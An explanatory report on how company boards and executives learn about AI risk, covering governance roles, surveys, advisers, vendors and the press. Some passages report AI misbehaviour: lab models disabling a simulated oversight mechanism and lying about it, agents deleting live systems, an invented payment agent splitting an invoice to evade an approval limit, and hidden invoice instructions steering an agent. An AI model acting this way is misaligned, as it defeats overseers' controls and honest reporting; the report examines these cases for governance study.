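# How corporate executives and boards learn about AI risk and what they do with it

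## Who decides about AI in a company, and what counts as AI risk

Companies that use artificial intelligence must decide which systems to buy, what those systems may do without a person's approval, and when to switch them off. In a large company, executives make most of these decisions, and a board of directors supervises the executives. Few executives or directors build or test AI, so they learn about its dangers from staff, advisers, the press and vendors (the companies that sell AI models or products built on them). Some of the dangers are familiar to any business, such as wrong answers, leaked data and wasted money. Others come from research on the most capable systems, including the possibility that an AI system may pursue something its makers and users did not intend, or that AI may do very large harm to society. Companies have long had ways of dealing with the familiar dangers, but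 it is much harder to establish whether worry about the others ever changes what a company buys or switches on.

### Who does what

Shareholders elect the board, which appoints the chief executive, supervises them and replaces them if necessary. The board oversees the company rather than running it day to day, which means making sure that someone identifies the serious risks, reports them and acts on them. Under the G20/OECD corporate governance principles, the board should also guide strategy, oversee major spending and set the company's risk appetite, which is the kind and amount of risk it will accept in pursuit of its goals. Some of this is also a legal duty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under Delaware law, directors breach their duty if they set up no reporting system at all or consciously ignore the red flags their system produces.

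Most directors of large listed companies are non-executive, meaning they have no other job at the company. The OECD principles note that such directors "do not typically have the same access to information as key managers". The principles propose giving them direct contact with people like the internal auditor and the head of risk, plus outside advice at the company's expense. Boards also hand detailed work to committees of a few directors. An audit committee oversees the accounts and internal controls, and some companies have separate committees for risk or digital security. The board could assign AI to any of these committees, but the full board would remain responsible for it.

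Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, supplies most of what the board reads. The chief information officer runs the computer systems and often approves new software. The chief information security officer, or CISO, protects systems and data from intruders. Only 49% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte had a CISO, up from 31% in 2023. The general counsel, the company's top lawyer, handles contracts, regulators and lawsuits. Risk staff keep the company-wide list of risks and press the managers responsible for each one to address it. Procurement staff select vendors, check them and negotiate terms.

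The Three Lines Model is the Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) standard template for dividing up this work, and the July 2026 revision in the IIA's *Statements of Position* addresses boards first. According to Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, the people who run an activity own its risks, specialists monitor and challenge them, and internal auditors check independently and report to the board. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts or data. If an agent works in the finance department, then under the model the head of finance owns the risk, the CISO questions the set-up, and an auditor later tests whether the controls work.

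In practice, companies give authority over AI to different people. In Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), 42% of organisations gave authority over AI purchases to the chief information officer or head of IT, and 10% to the chief executive. Schellman, which sells AI assessments, points out that the executive who approves a tool usually also answers for its failures, and so has a reason to rate it low-risk. Responsibility for AI governance often lies with other teams. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, used survey answers from spring 2024 and found that responsibility lay with the privacy team in 22% of organisations, legal and compliance in another 22%, IT in 17% and security in only 5%. When ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, asked in 2026 who was ultimately responsible for AI, a fifth of respondents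 did not know.

Boards and executives also disagree about whether anyone is in charge of AI. Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, reports that 34% of senior executives told the consultancy Pearl Meyer it was consistently clear who makes AI decisions, compared with 53% of directors. An earlier Pearl Meyer survey found the opposite, with directors more concerned than executives about ownership. The later poll had only 116 respondents across four groups, so its percentages are weak evidence. Pearl Meyer's Peter Thies, explaining the earlier result to Fortune (2026), said that executives see AI as a shared task because it involves technology, personnel, finance and legal work. Directors hear about it from the chief executive and a few others, and conclude that nobody is in charge.

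### Kinds of AI risk

Operational AI risk is the risk of ordinary business harm, such as wrong outputs, data leaks, bias claims, copyright suits and wasted spending. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live system as a duplicate and erased it, along with a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data and later wrote that he had relied on the agent too much.

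Misuse and attacks require a person with a motive. A fraudster might clone a finance director's voice and phone to request an urgent transfer, or hide an instruction in the text of an invoice so that an AI agent processing the invoice follows it.

An AI system can be misaligned even if no one attacks it and none of its software is broken. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. In one of their examples, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The agent was competent, but training had given it the wrong goal. In other laboratory results, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated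 oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large damage to society, whatever the cause. The damage could come from loss of human control over AI, large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, for example. People often discuss catastrophic risk together with misalignment, and the two overlap, but a misaligned agent may only irritate a customer. Catastrophic harm also doesn't require misalignment, since a terrorist could do enormous harm with an AI system that follows instructions exactly.

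A company that merely buys AI still makes choices that affect how severe a loss of control would be. It might reasonably think both problems belong to the frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose models, because it has no say in how they train a model. But Bengio and colleagues also tie severity to things the customer decides, including how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do, such as "initiating financial transactions". Not every list of AI risks for directors has a category for these choices. NC State's ERM Initiative's *The 3 Categories of AI Risk*, based on work with the consultancy Protiviti, lists cybersecurity and data, integration with existing operations, and talent.

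### Why the label matters

In an invented case, a manufacturer lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent matches invoices to orders and may send up to €10,000 on its own; a manager must approve anything larger. Its instructions are to clear the queue by the end of each month. On the 31st, an invoice for €46,000 is still waiting and the manager is on holiday. The agent pays the invoice in five transfers of €9,200. The supplier is genuine and the company owed the money.

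Suppose the finance systems team notices first and finds that the payment software checks the limit for each transfer but never adds up the transfers against one invoice. They treat this as a software error, write a new rule and close the ticket. The chief information officer sees at most one more item in a monthly count. The board hears nothing, which is reasonable enough, since nobody has lost money.

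To a security analyst, the same five transfers look like someone using valid credentials to get around an approval control. The CISO suspends the agent's account and searches for an intruder or for hidden text in the invoice. The general counsel asks whether the bank, the insurer or a regulator needs to know. The audit committee may well get a briefing, because money left the company without authorisation. Security teams can expect more of this work. Gartner analyst Craig Porter told a 2026 conference that companies' own agents now commonly cause unintended events that CISOs must manage, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*.

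Now suppose someone reads the agent's log and finds that the agent noted the approval limit, then planned to split the payment so that the queue would clear on time. That looks like misalignment. The new rule blocks one workaround, but the same model may find another, and it may be running in other departments. Someone should tell the vendor, every manager with a similar agent, and whoever decides how much freedom agents get across the company. It is hard to say whose job that would be, because the problem is neither a bug for the systems team nor an intrusion for the security team.

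All of these descriptions fit the event. Which one people settle on depends partly on who examines it first and partly on whether anyone kept the log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what information developers and the companies deploying agents should retain for investigators. Embarrassment probably matters too, since calling the event misalignment raises doubts about the decision to buy the system, while calling it a software error reflects badly on hardly anyone.

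Amazon has had a dispute of this sort. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times account of a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, after engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes on its own. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that the outage hit a single service in one region and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused it. The two accounts are compatible, because someone gave the agent too much access and the agent used it. The Decoder notes that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the outage, which reduced the agent's freedom whether the outage is classed as user error or an AI failure.

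The label given to an incident can also change as information moves up to senior management. Before an Amazon operations meeting in March 2026 about a series of outages, internal documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to Nolan, CNBC reported that the phrase was gone by the time of the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

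Filing by department also makes patterns harder to notice. If five departments each file one ticket about an agent behaving oddly, each ticket looks like a small problem, and only someone who saw all five would suspect a pattern. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) argues that company-wide risks in general are harder to detect when each function keeps its information to itself. It cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature system for coordinating that work.

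### From a warning to a changed decision

Suppose a developer publishes test results in which its model sometimes works around restrictions. Someone at a customer company has to read them, or hear about them from a consultant or journalist, and put them into a briefing. The chair of the board or of a committee has to put the briefing on an agenda. Management then has to act on the discussion, for example by setting a rule about agents, adding a contract term or narrowing a permission. The warning has no effect until it changes a purchase or a deployment.

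Frontier developers write down parts of this path. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which a report on a model's capabilities goes to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who decide and then share the decision and the report with the board. Companies that buy AI have looser arrangements. Schellman found that 54% of organisations regularly report on AI governance to their board or its equivalent, and that 36% of boards regularly discuss AI from third parties. A security engineer can also withdraw an AI agent's payment access in an afternoon without telling any directors, so a company may have acted on a risk that its board never discussed.

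Evidence about what companies do with warnings comes in three strengths. The weakest is concern, where someone says they are worried. The next is procedure, where a rule, a committee or a contract term exists. The strongest is decision, where the company changed a purchase or a deployment.

| Step | What an outsider can usually see | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Test reports, incident reports, news stories | That a warning existed |
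| Briefing | Very little; survey answers hint at it | Concern |
| Agenda | The committee in charge, if the company names it; rarely the minutes | Concern, or procedure if the item is a standing one |
| Rule, contract or permission | Some policies; few contracts or settings | Procedure |
| Changed decision | An announcement, a leak or a court document | Decision, if the reason is also known |

Surveys mostly measure concern, because it is easy for executives to report, but some also cover procedure. In PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026), 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk, which could mean anything from a two-page policy to a working veto. Company disclosures are better evidence of procedure. Before its annual meeting, a listed US company sends shareholders a proxy statement that describes its directors and committees. Its annual report,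 the Form 10-K, contains risk factors, which are risks the company thinks could be material to investors. A risk factor about AI shows that the company named the risk, but not that anyone acted on it.

Decisions leave the least public evidence. To recognise one, an outsider needs to know what the company would otherwise have done and why it changed course. A company may turn down an agent for several reasons at once, such as price, a poor trial and fear of misalignment. Board minutes and most contracts are confidential. A company that cancelled a deployment for fear of misalignment would have little reason to announce it, so the shortage of public cases is only weak evidence that there are none. The AWS peer-review rule is a public example of a changed deployment, but Amazon denies that AI was the cause.

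The available evidence comes largely from organisations with an interest in the findings. Schellman sells AI assessments, PwC sells risk advice, and Credo AI, which published the governance survey with the privacy association IAPP, sells governance software. All three would benefit from a finding that companies are unprepared. The respondents are also assessing their own employers. Incident records rely heavily on disclosures by AI developers. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources and two that companies shared anonymously. Of the public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause of the December outage but never released it, and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people for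 its reporting, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

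## Where executives and directors get their information about AI risk

Directors mostly learn about AI in meetings, from the executives they supervise. The most detailed evidence comes from Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey conducted in March and April 2026 with the Society for Corporate Governance, an association for people who organise and advise boards. The respondents came from 92 public and 14 private companies. Deloitte gave them a list of steps and asked which their board had taken in the past six months "to enhance AI competence and fluency". Of the 69 public-company respondents who answered, 77% selected management briefings or education sessions during meetings, 39% selected courses outside meetings, and 26% selected presentations by external experts. Fewer boards had made more permanent changes, with 14% having considered AI expertise when recruiting directors and 4%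 having made it a factor in evaluations.

These figures cover AI competence, which is broader than risk, so a session on cutting costs with AI counts as much as one on agents that exceed their permissions. The respondents were also mostly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, who prepare the agenda and papers for board meetings. They know who presented at the last meeting but may not know what directors read on their own. When the audit and consulting firm KPMG asked in 2024 how boards were learning about generative AI, nearly three-quarters relied on directors educating themselves, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2024). Half used management presentations and 36% used outside training or resources. Management briefings may have overtaken self-education since then, or self-education may have gone uncounted because Deloitte's list had no entry for private reading.

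### Briefings from management

The chief information officer, the chief information security officer or the executive in charge of an AI project usually writes the board's briefing on AI risk. Directors get it as a few pages or slides in the board book, the bundle of papers sent out before a meeting, and then hear a presentation and ask questions. Most boards get these briefings only occasionally. *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports the results of Protiviti's global survey of 772 directors and executives.

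Boards influence what they hear about AI by what they ask for. In its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body, asked what boards had done to oversee AI. It found that 62% had set aside time for a discussion by the full board, 53% had asked management how AI could affect the company's future workforce needs, and 49% had assessed the risks of AI.

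Few boards seem to receive regular metrics on AI, but the evidence is thin. McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* (December 2025) reports that about 15% of boards receive AI-related metrics. Its footnote cites NACD's survey of private companies, not a survey of boards in general. The question about AI oversight activities in NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* received 65 answers. If the 15% comes from that question, it represents about ten boards.

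Many directors do not regularly get current operating data between meetings. Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) asked more than 200 directors of US public companies in autumn 2025 how often they received such data in real time or near real time. Nine per cent said always, 38% said often, and 53% said sometimes, rarely or never. The question covered performance data in general, but the delay matters more for AI agents than for most things a board oversees, because a manager can widen an agent's permissions the day after a quarterly meeting. Directors have also told NACD that they want risk reports to look further ahead. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) describes a gap between how boards discuss risk and the information they need to judge whether the company could withstand a shock.

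### When a project's sponsor reports its risks

The executive who wanted an AI system often tells the board how safe it is. In the invented case of the manufacturer whose payment agent split a €46,000 invoice into five transfers, the head of finance asked for the agent and so writes the board's paper on its performance. They might report a gap in the payment software's controls that caused no loss and that staff closed within a week. All of that is true, and the head of finance may believe the problem is solved. But a director who reads the paper has no reason to ask whether the agent knew about the transfer limit, and the person who read the agent's log isn't at the meeting.

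Pearl Meyer's earlier survey of 108 executives and directors, conducted in February and March 2026, is consistent with this. Gerut (2026), in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*, reports that every director surveyed thought the senior team worked as a cohesive unit, while only 66% of top executives agreed. Asked what mattered most to being ready for AI, 49% of executives put data quality, infrastructure and security in their top three, compared with 18% of directors. Brad Jayne, who co-wrote the survey report, told Gerut that boards hear the story and support the investment without spending enough time on where it will affect the organisation. He said executives might assure the board that they have AI under control, then admit among themselves that "We have no idea how we're going to do this."

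Jayne was talking about strategy, and Pearl Meyer did not ask whether anyone had softened or withheld a warning. The number of directors behind those percentages must also be small. Still, executives themselves concede the general point. For *Board effectiveness* (2026), PwC asked more than 500 executives what management could do to help the board. The most common answer, chosen by 32 per cent, was to be more transparent about key risks or internal challenges. PwC did not limit the question to AI.

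Project owners usually know the system best, so adding a second account from someone who does not depend on the project is a better remedy than keeping the owners out of the boardroom. Directors seem to value such accounts. When Corporate Board Member asked them which data sources on compliance they found most valuable, allowing two choices, 58% chose management reports and 56% chose reports from internal audit or the risk committee. But an audit report helps with the payment agent only if the auditor looks at the agent's log as well as the payment limit.

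Directors could also talk to the people who run the system, but few ask to. In a Corporate Board Member survey that listed ways to improve board oversight, 45% of respondents wanted more exposure to outside experts, 17% wanted more direct contact with employees at various levels, and 12% wanted more direct contact with other top executives. An outside expert can explain how agents fail in general, but won't know about the five transfers unless someone at the company mentions them.

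### Courses and associations

Directors' associations, universities and business schools offer courses, conferences and certificates, and the company often pays the fees. Larger companies seem to use them more. In Deloitte's survey, 44% of respondents from companies worth over $10 billion reported courses outside meetings, compared with 25% from those worth $2 billion to $10 billion. Only ten respondents from private companies answered this question, and four of them said their boards had taken no specific steps.

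Directors appear to want more AI education than they get. CIO Dive reports that nearly two in five of the more than 600 public-company directors in a 2025 PwC survey thought their board had not had enough education on AI. In a report that year from the Diligent Institute, the research arm of a company that sells board software, almost a third of directors said they had sought AI education. Formal training plans are less common. In KPMG's *Boardroom Lens on Generative AI* (2025), a survey of 93 US directors that January and February, 10% said their board had a formal plan for training on generative AI, down from 14% a year earlier, though with samples this small the drop could be due to chance.

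Some directors see their own knowledge as the weak point. Of the 84 private-company respondents to an NACD survey, 27% chose director education and expertise as the single most critical factor in overseeing AI well, while only 17% chose the information and metrics that the board receives. This is a little surprising because boards depend so much on management's papers, but a director who knows little about AI may also struggle to tell what a paper leaves out.

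Management and the board may be learning the same things at the same time, according to directors at a university forum quoted in Drexel LeBow's *2026 Directors Dialogue Digest* (2026). CIO Dive reports that the chief information officer of Ally Financial, a US bank, planned a day of AI training for the bank's executive committee, so the executives' teacher was also the person in charge of the company's AI.

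### Consultancies, audit firms and law firms

A company can pay advisers for work on its own situation, such as a presentation to the board or a review of its controls. The same firms also give away surveys, articles and lists of questions for directors because this material brings in clients. KPMG found that 33% of boards were using outside expertise in generative AI in early 2025, up from 29% a year before. Neither KPMG nor Deloitte separated consultants from lawyers, academics or vendors when counting outside experts.

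Much of the education that looks independent also comes from these firms. Deloitte wrote its 2026 survey report with the Society for Corporate Governance. NACD's annual outlook for directors includes articles by Deloitte and the audit firm RSM, according to NACD's *Boards prioritize strategic execution, technology and people heading into 2026*. KPMG and the business school INSEAD developed a set of AI principles for boards (Fortune, 2026). A director who takes a course, reads the association's magazine and hires a consultant may think she has three sources when much of the material came from one firm.

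In *Management Fashion* (1996), Eric Abrahamson argued that consultancies, business schools and the business press compete to identify managers' worries and supply techniques that seem both rational and new. In a 1999 study, he and Gregory Fairchild examined one such technique, the quality circle, in which small groups of workers met to solve production problems. American companies adopted quality circles around 1980 and dropped most of them within a decade. The study found that writing about quality circles was emotional and enthusiastic as they spread and more careful as they declined. Neither work tested the theory on AI. If it applies, directors will hear similar advice from many firms at once, and that agreement will be weak evidence that the advice works.

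Law firms also combine free bulletins with paid advice. The bulletins cover new rules, court cases and what other boards are doing. JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (February 2026), a law-firm bulletin, reports that boards continue to consult AI experts and compare themselves with industry peers. Paid advice usually comes through the general counsel, who chooses the firm and decides what to ask. A law firm will therefore probably hear about a misbehaving AI agent only if somebody has already recognised a legal problem.

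### Peers, vendors and the press

Many directors sit on several boards or meet directors of other companies, and they compare notes. *Chief Executive Scanning, Environmental Characteristics, and Company Performance* (1988), by Richard Daft, Juhani Sormunen and Don Parks, drew on interviews with the chief executives of 50 manufacturing companies. When part of the business environment seemed more uncertain and important, the executives gathered information about it more often and relied more on personal contacts. At the time, technology worried them less than customers, competitors and the economy. The study is nearly forty years old and does not cover AI, so it is at most a reason to expect that directors will ask people they know.

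Tapestry Networks' *Artificial intelligence and the board* (2025) describes such conversations in unusual detail. Tapestry brought together audit committee chairs from large US companies for six meetings between March and June 2025. The audit firm EY supports the network and had staff at every meeting. At least five of the guest speakers were technology or data executives from companies whose own audit chairs took part, including the utility Entergy and the credit bureau Equifax, so some of what these directors heard was a briefing from another company's management. According to Tapestry's summary, the directors had been concerned about bias, fairness, data quality and privacy, and one guest added attackers who use AI, all of which are operational or security risks.

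Vendors mostly present to management, which passes some of what they say on to directors, but they sometimes speak to directors themselves. The chief operating officer of Box, which sells software for storing and managing documents, spoke to Tapestry's audit chairs about the value AI can draw from a company's documents. Another guest, Entergy's chief AI officer Andy Quick, was more sceptical of the sales pitches, saying, "A lot of people are selling solutions that just aren't 100% there." Deloitte's survey doesn't list vendors separately, but some could be among the external experts that 26% of respondents reported.

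Subscribers, advertisers and sponsors pay for the business and trade press, but advisers supply much of its material. Governance Intelligence's *How boards are assessing AI risk for strategic advantage* (2025), published in September 2025, opens in nearly the same words as a KPMG (2025) paper and refers to "our board survey". A Fortune article on directors' use of AI relies on a survey finding that matches one in the *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) from OnBoard, which sells board software. Figures can also be credited to the wrong source as they are repeated. Sivesind's *The AI Reckoning* (2025) and, a few months later, Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) both credited a McKinsey survey with the finding that 66% of directors say their boards have little or no knowledge or experience of AI. The figure is Deloitte's, and the first source in McKinsey's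 footnote is Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Governance of AI* (2025), a republished Deloitte memo.

### Insurers, governments and safety researchers

An insurer may ask about AI when a company buys or renews cover, and the answers can affect the price or the exclusions. The company's risk staff or its broker normally handle these questions, so the board sees the insurer's view as a line in a paper about renewal. Governments publish laws, guidance and risk assessments, but these too tend to reach the board through the general counsel's summary or a law firm's bulletin, apart from the occasional direct warning. Even on compliance, where regulators ought to matter most, only 13% of Corporate Board Member's survey respondents counted regulators and industry associations among their most valuable sources.

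Warnings about misalignment come mainly from AI developers, outside evaluators and academics. Developers pay for their own system cards, while grants, governments or developers fund much of the rest. The documents are free to read, but they are long, technical and written mostly for specialists. Neither Deloitte nor Corporate Board Member let respondents say whether they had read a system card, an evaluator's report or any safety research, or asked which sources they trust on AI risk. The question about compliance comes closest, but a director might reasonably trust management on compliance and not on how a new AI agent will behave.

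Executives and directors sometimes hear from academics. Tapestry's guests included Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, and Kevin Lynch, a robotics professor at Northwestern. Hoofnagle warned that new employees may paste company information into ChatGPT without thinking, and Lynch talked about robots with dexterous hands. Steve Weber, a Berkeley professor who also advises companies, addressed unfamiliar risks more directly. He suggested giving one person a budget and an office separate from the chief risk officer's, to investigate emerging risks and explain them in plain language. A company that did this would have at least one person whose job included reading system cards.

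### AI assistants

Directors can now ask an AI assistant questions without asking management first. Nolen (2026), in *Board AI use rises*, and OnBoard both report that large majorities use generative AI for board work. Findings from other surveys are much less consistent, largely because they covered different groups and topics.

| Source | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | Directors among 531 governance professionals; survey closed June 2026 | 92% had used AI for board work in the past six months |
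| Nolen | 104 directors of US public companies; published June 2026 | 82% had used generative AI for board work in the past six months |
| PwC | 556 directors; 2025 | 35% said their board used AI in its oversight role |
| Deloitte | 73 public-company respondents, mostly corporate secretaries and lawyers; March–April 2026 | 71% did not know whether directors had used AI for meeting-related work |

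A director who asks ChatGPT about a board paper at home would count in the first two rows but might not count in the third, and the corporate secretary answering the survey in the fourth probably wouldn't know about it. Gartner's *How General Counsel Can Drive Board AI Adoption* gives a figure of 18%, but this is the share of boards that actively use AI tools. The two highest figures come from surveys by companies that sell software to boards, or by their partners. Even so, the bias would have to be very large for the true share to be below half when the reported figure is 82%.

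Whether AI tools help directors learn about AI risk depends on how they use them. In OnBoard's survey, 54% of directors who used AI had it summarise board books and other documents. A summary of management's paper will lack whatever management left out, and may drop a caveat that management included. Research is more promising, and 40% used AI to research topics or analyse data for board materials. Nolen found that 68% of directors on a risk committee had used it to learn about unfamiliar technical topics, compared with 44% of other directors. Such a director could ask what evaluators have found about a model the company is about to buy, and get an answer that no one on the project had edited. It is unclear whether many do, because neither survey reports which topics directors looked up. Only 7% of OnBoard's respondents said AI had strengthened risk identification and oversight on their board.

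The assistants also come from companies with a stake in their answers. ChatGPT was the most common tool in OnBoard's survey, at 58%, followed by Microsoft's Copilot at 53%. A director who asks ChatGPT whether it is safe to give agents more freedom may get a good answer, but not from an independent source, because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also sells agents.

Some people in the industry expect AI to replace part of the advice that boards now buy. Diligent's chief executive told Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, that clients were asking for AI specialists, such as an expert on the Middle East or on sustainability, to fill gaps in directors' knowledge. At Lloyds Banking Group, executives and directors reportedly both use an AI agent to plan agendas and analyse material before high-level meetings. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, worries about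 groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand. His concern seems fair when the people presenting a proposal and the people questioning it have prepared with the same system.

Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, is more hopeful. She works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software for boards, and argues that AI narrows the information gap between directors and management by giving directors analytical abilities that mainly management used to have. This is plausible for published information. A director of the manufacturer could learn from an AI assistant that agents sometimes work around spending limits, and get the suggestion to ask for the logs, but she could not learn from it that the company's own agent had done so in the last week of the month, because the log is on the finance department's system and the incident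 is not in the board book.

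## How to judge what consultancies, vendors and the trade press say

Most of what a director can read about AI risk without going through management comes from consultancies, audit firms, software vendors and the trade press. Nearly all of them earn money when companies adopt AI, buy protection from it, or do both.

### What the guidance tells boards

Three texts from 2026 show what some of the largest advisers tell directors. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*, a guide from August, is the longest. In February, Henderson and Smith set out EY's advice in *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*. Gloede's *Boards must avoid sleepwalking into the AI era* summarises for Fortune's readers the board principles that KPMG wrote with INSEAD. All three firms audit large companies and sell advice, so this small sample leaves out law firms and specialist consultancies.

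| Guidance | Risks it names | Misalignment or catastrophic risk? | Main advice to boards | Related services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Model, data, infrastructure, user, legal and process risks | Neither; closest is that systems can "behave unpredictably" | Check that management keeps an inventory of AI, reviews riskier uses more closely and has triggers for telling the board | AI assurance |
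| Henderson and Smith (EY) | Wrong or biased output, careless AI-written work, legal liability, loss of junior talent | Neither; closest is "unintended behaviors" | Weigh the risk of moving too slowly; have systems tested; make someone accountable for AI's work | AI strategy, technology transformation, risk consulting |
| Gloede (KPMG) | Third-party tools, opaque models, wider openings for attackers, loss of trust | Neither; closest is that systems are "probabilistic rather than deterministic" | Learn enough to question management; keep people responsible; make "responsible acceleration" possible | Risk services, "Trusted AI" |

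PwC does use the word "alignment", but it means managers agreeing with one another, or technology projects matching business goals.

A company could still catch some misaligned behaviour by following this advice. PwC wants management to sort AI uses into tiers, using criteria that include "autonomous action" and business impact, and to give the top tier more testing and more reporting to the board. The manufacturer's payment agent, which split an invoice to get round its approval limit, acts on its own and moves money, so it would belong in a high tier even if nobody called its behaviour misaligned. But the guide would be less useful to the person who later read the agent's log. The event fits PwC's "process impact" category, which covers problems caused by adding AI to an existing workflow without assessing it properly. Someone who filed it there would probably fix the workflow without investigating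 further.

Henderson and Smith recommend third-party assessments and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A good red team might well discover that an agent works around spending limits. But Henderson and Smith's examples are mostly of inaccurate output, bias and careless use, and a board that had read only about those might not ask the testers to look for anything else.

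EY had widened its subject matter by November. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) is written for directors and covers an accord on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In this case, government policy gave EY a reason to raise superintelligence with boards.

### Who gains from the advice

An adviser can help a company adopt AI and then charge it for checking the result. PwC's guide suggests that internal audit or a third party might validate the riskiest systems, and it ends with a list of contacts that includes the firm's chief AI officer and its AI assurance leader. The guide's sample measures for boards include the share of high-risk systems with an independent assessment and the share of eligible employees who use approved AI tools every day. Both measures are reasonable, but a board that raised both would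 probably also buy more of PwC's services.

All three texts lean towards adoption, to different degrees. Henderson and Smith tell boards to rethink their risk appetite to include "the risk of not moving boldly enough". They say that companies which rebuild their processes around AI can improve efficiency by more than 90%, and they support this with the experience of EY's own leaders. Gloede is more balanced, saying that boards should neither slow AI down for its own sake nor cheer it on without scrutiny, but the phrase "responsible acceleration" still implies that the company should accelerate.

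Among S&P 500 companies from 2022 to 2025, excluding AI suppliers such as Nvidia, PwC found that those investing more than 0.5% of revenue in AI beat the median shareholder return in their sector by 21%, while those investing less fell 2% short. PwC is right to add that the message isn't simply to spend more, because a company that is already doing well has more money to spend on AI. In the same guide, PwC reports that 56% of chief executives in its own survey had gained neither revenue nor savings from AI. It also tells boards that lagging can be a deliberate choice when the business case is weak.

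EY's Henderson and Smith advise boards to evaluate each member of management partly on the value they get from AI, within the agreed risk appetite. This could make it harder for boards to hear about problems, because the same executives write the board's papers on AI risk. In Dataiku's *7 career-making AI decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026), 85% of chief information officers (CIOs) already expected their pay to be linked to measurable AI outcomes. Adding targets for reported incidents and tested controls would reduce this conflict of interest, though executives can game those too.

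Software vendors often publish a survey that finds a problem, then offer a product to solve it. In the press release *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools*, Jitterbit reports a survey finding that buyers want "AI accountability" and says its platform provides it. Collibra (2026), which calls itself "the enterprise AI control plane", commissioned a poll of just over 300 American technology decision-makers, 72% of whom felt that AI initiatives were falling short. Non-profits also publish with vendors. A Cloud Security Alliance press release about agents that exceed their permissions includes a passage promoting Zenity, which sells security software for agents.

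The trade press constantly needs stories, and vendors supply ready-made ones. The Datatech Times' *Cloudera survey* (2026) reports that 89% of enterprises had redesigned AI uses because of cost. The data company Cloudera paid for the poll of 1,500 IT leaders behind that figure. The site discloses that an AI assistant drafted the article from Cloudera's announcement and that an editor checked and revised it. Few outlets are so open about this. Two others, IT Brief New Zealand and SecurityBrief Asia, covered a Dataiku survey in the same words, so they count as one source. Events have sponsors too. EY, for example, supported and attended the audit chairs' meetings.

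### Why the material is still worth reading

These firms see far more companies than any director does. For their February memo, Henderson and Smith drew on EY's work with clients, conversations with directors, Fortune 100 companies' disclosures, and interviews with 19 people who oversee voting at institutional investors that together manage $45 trillion. A director on three boards can't collect that kind of evidence, and academic researchers would take much longer to publish it.

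Some of the advice is also good. PwC suggests that boards ask management what the most significant issue it has dealt with since the last meeting was, and how it was resolved. At the manufacturer, that question would at least give someone an opening to mention the payment agent. PwC also recommends agreeing in advance which incidents management must bring to the board. A board could do both without hiring PwC.

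A finding can be true even if the firm publishing it has a commercial interest. Vendors fund surveys that nobody else would, and an audit firm that gave clients reckless advice would eventually suffer for it. Commercial interest is more likely to bias which risks a firm writes about and how urgently it tells boards to adopt AI. A director can therefore rely on these texts more for advice on how to set up an inventory or an escalation rule than for advice on how much freedom to give an AI agent, or whether the company needs one.

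### Did AI agents "go rogue" at over half of UK firms?

Headlines can make a survey result sound more dramatic than it is. In a September 2026 survey for Dataiku, Harris Poll questioned 685 CIOs in eight countries. In the UK, 53% said that an AI agent had broken company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries (The News International, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue*, 2026). TechRadar reported the survey under the headline *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026), with the tagline "Don't say Skynet", a reference to the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

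The article does not say how many of the CIOs were British. If Harris Poll divided its sample evenly, there were about 86, and the 53% represents about 45 of them. A random sample of 86 has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The CIOs in the other seven countries would then average about 28%, so the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The gap could still come from who agreed to take part, how they understood the question, or how willing they were to admit to an incident.

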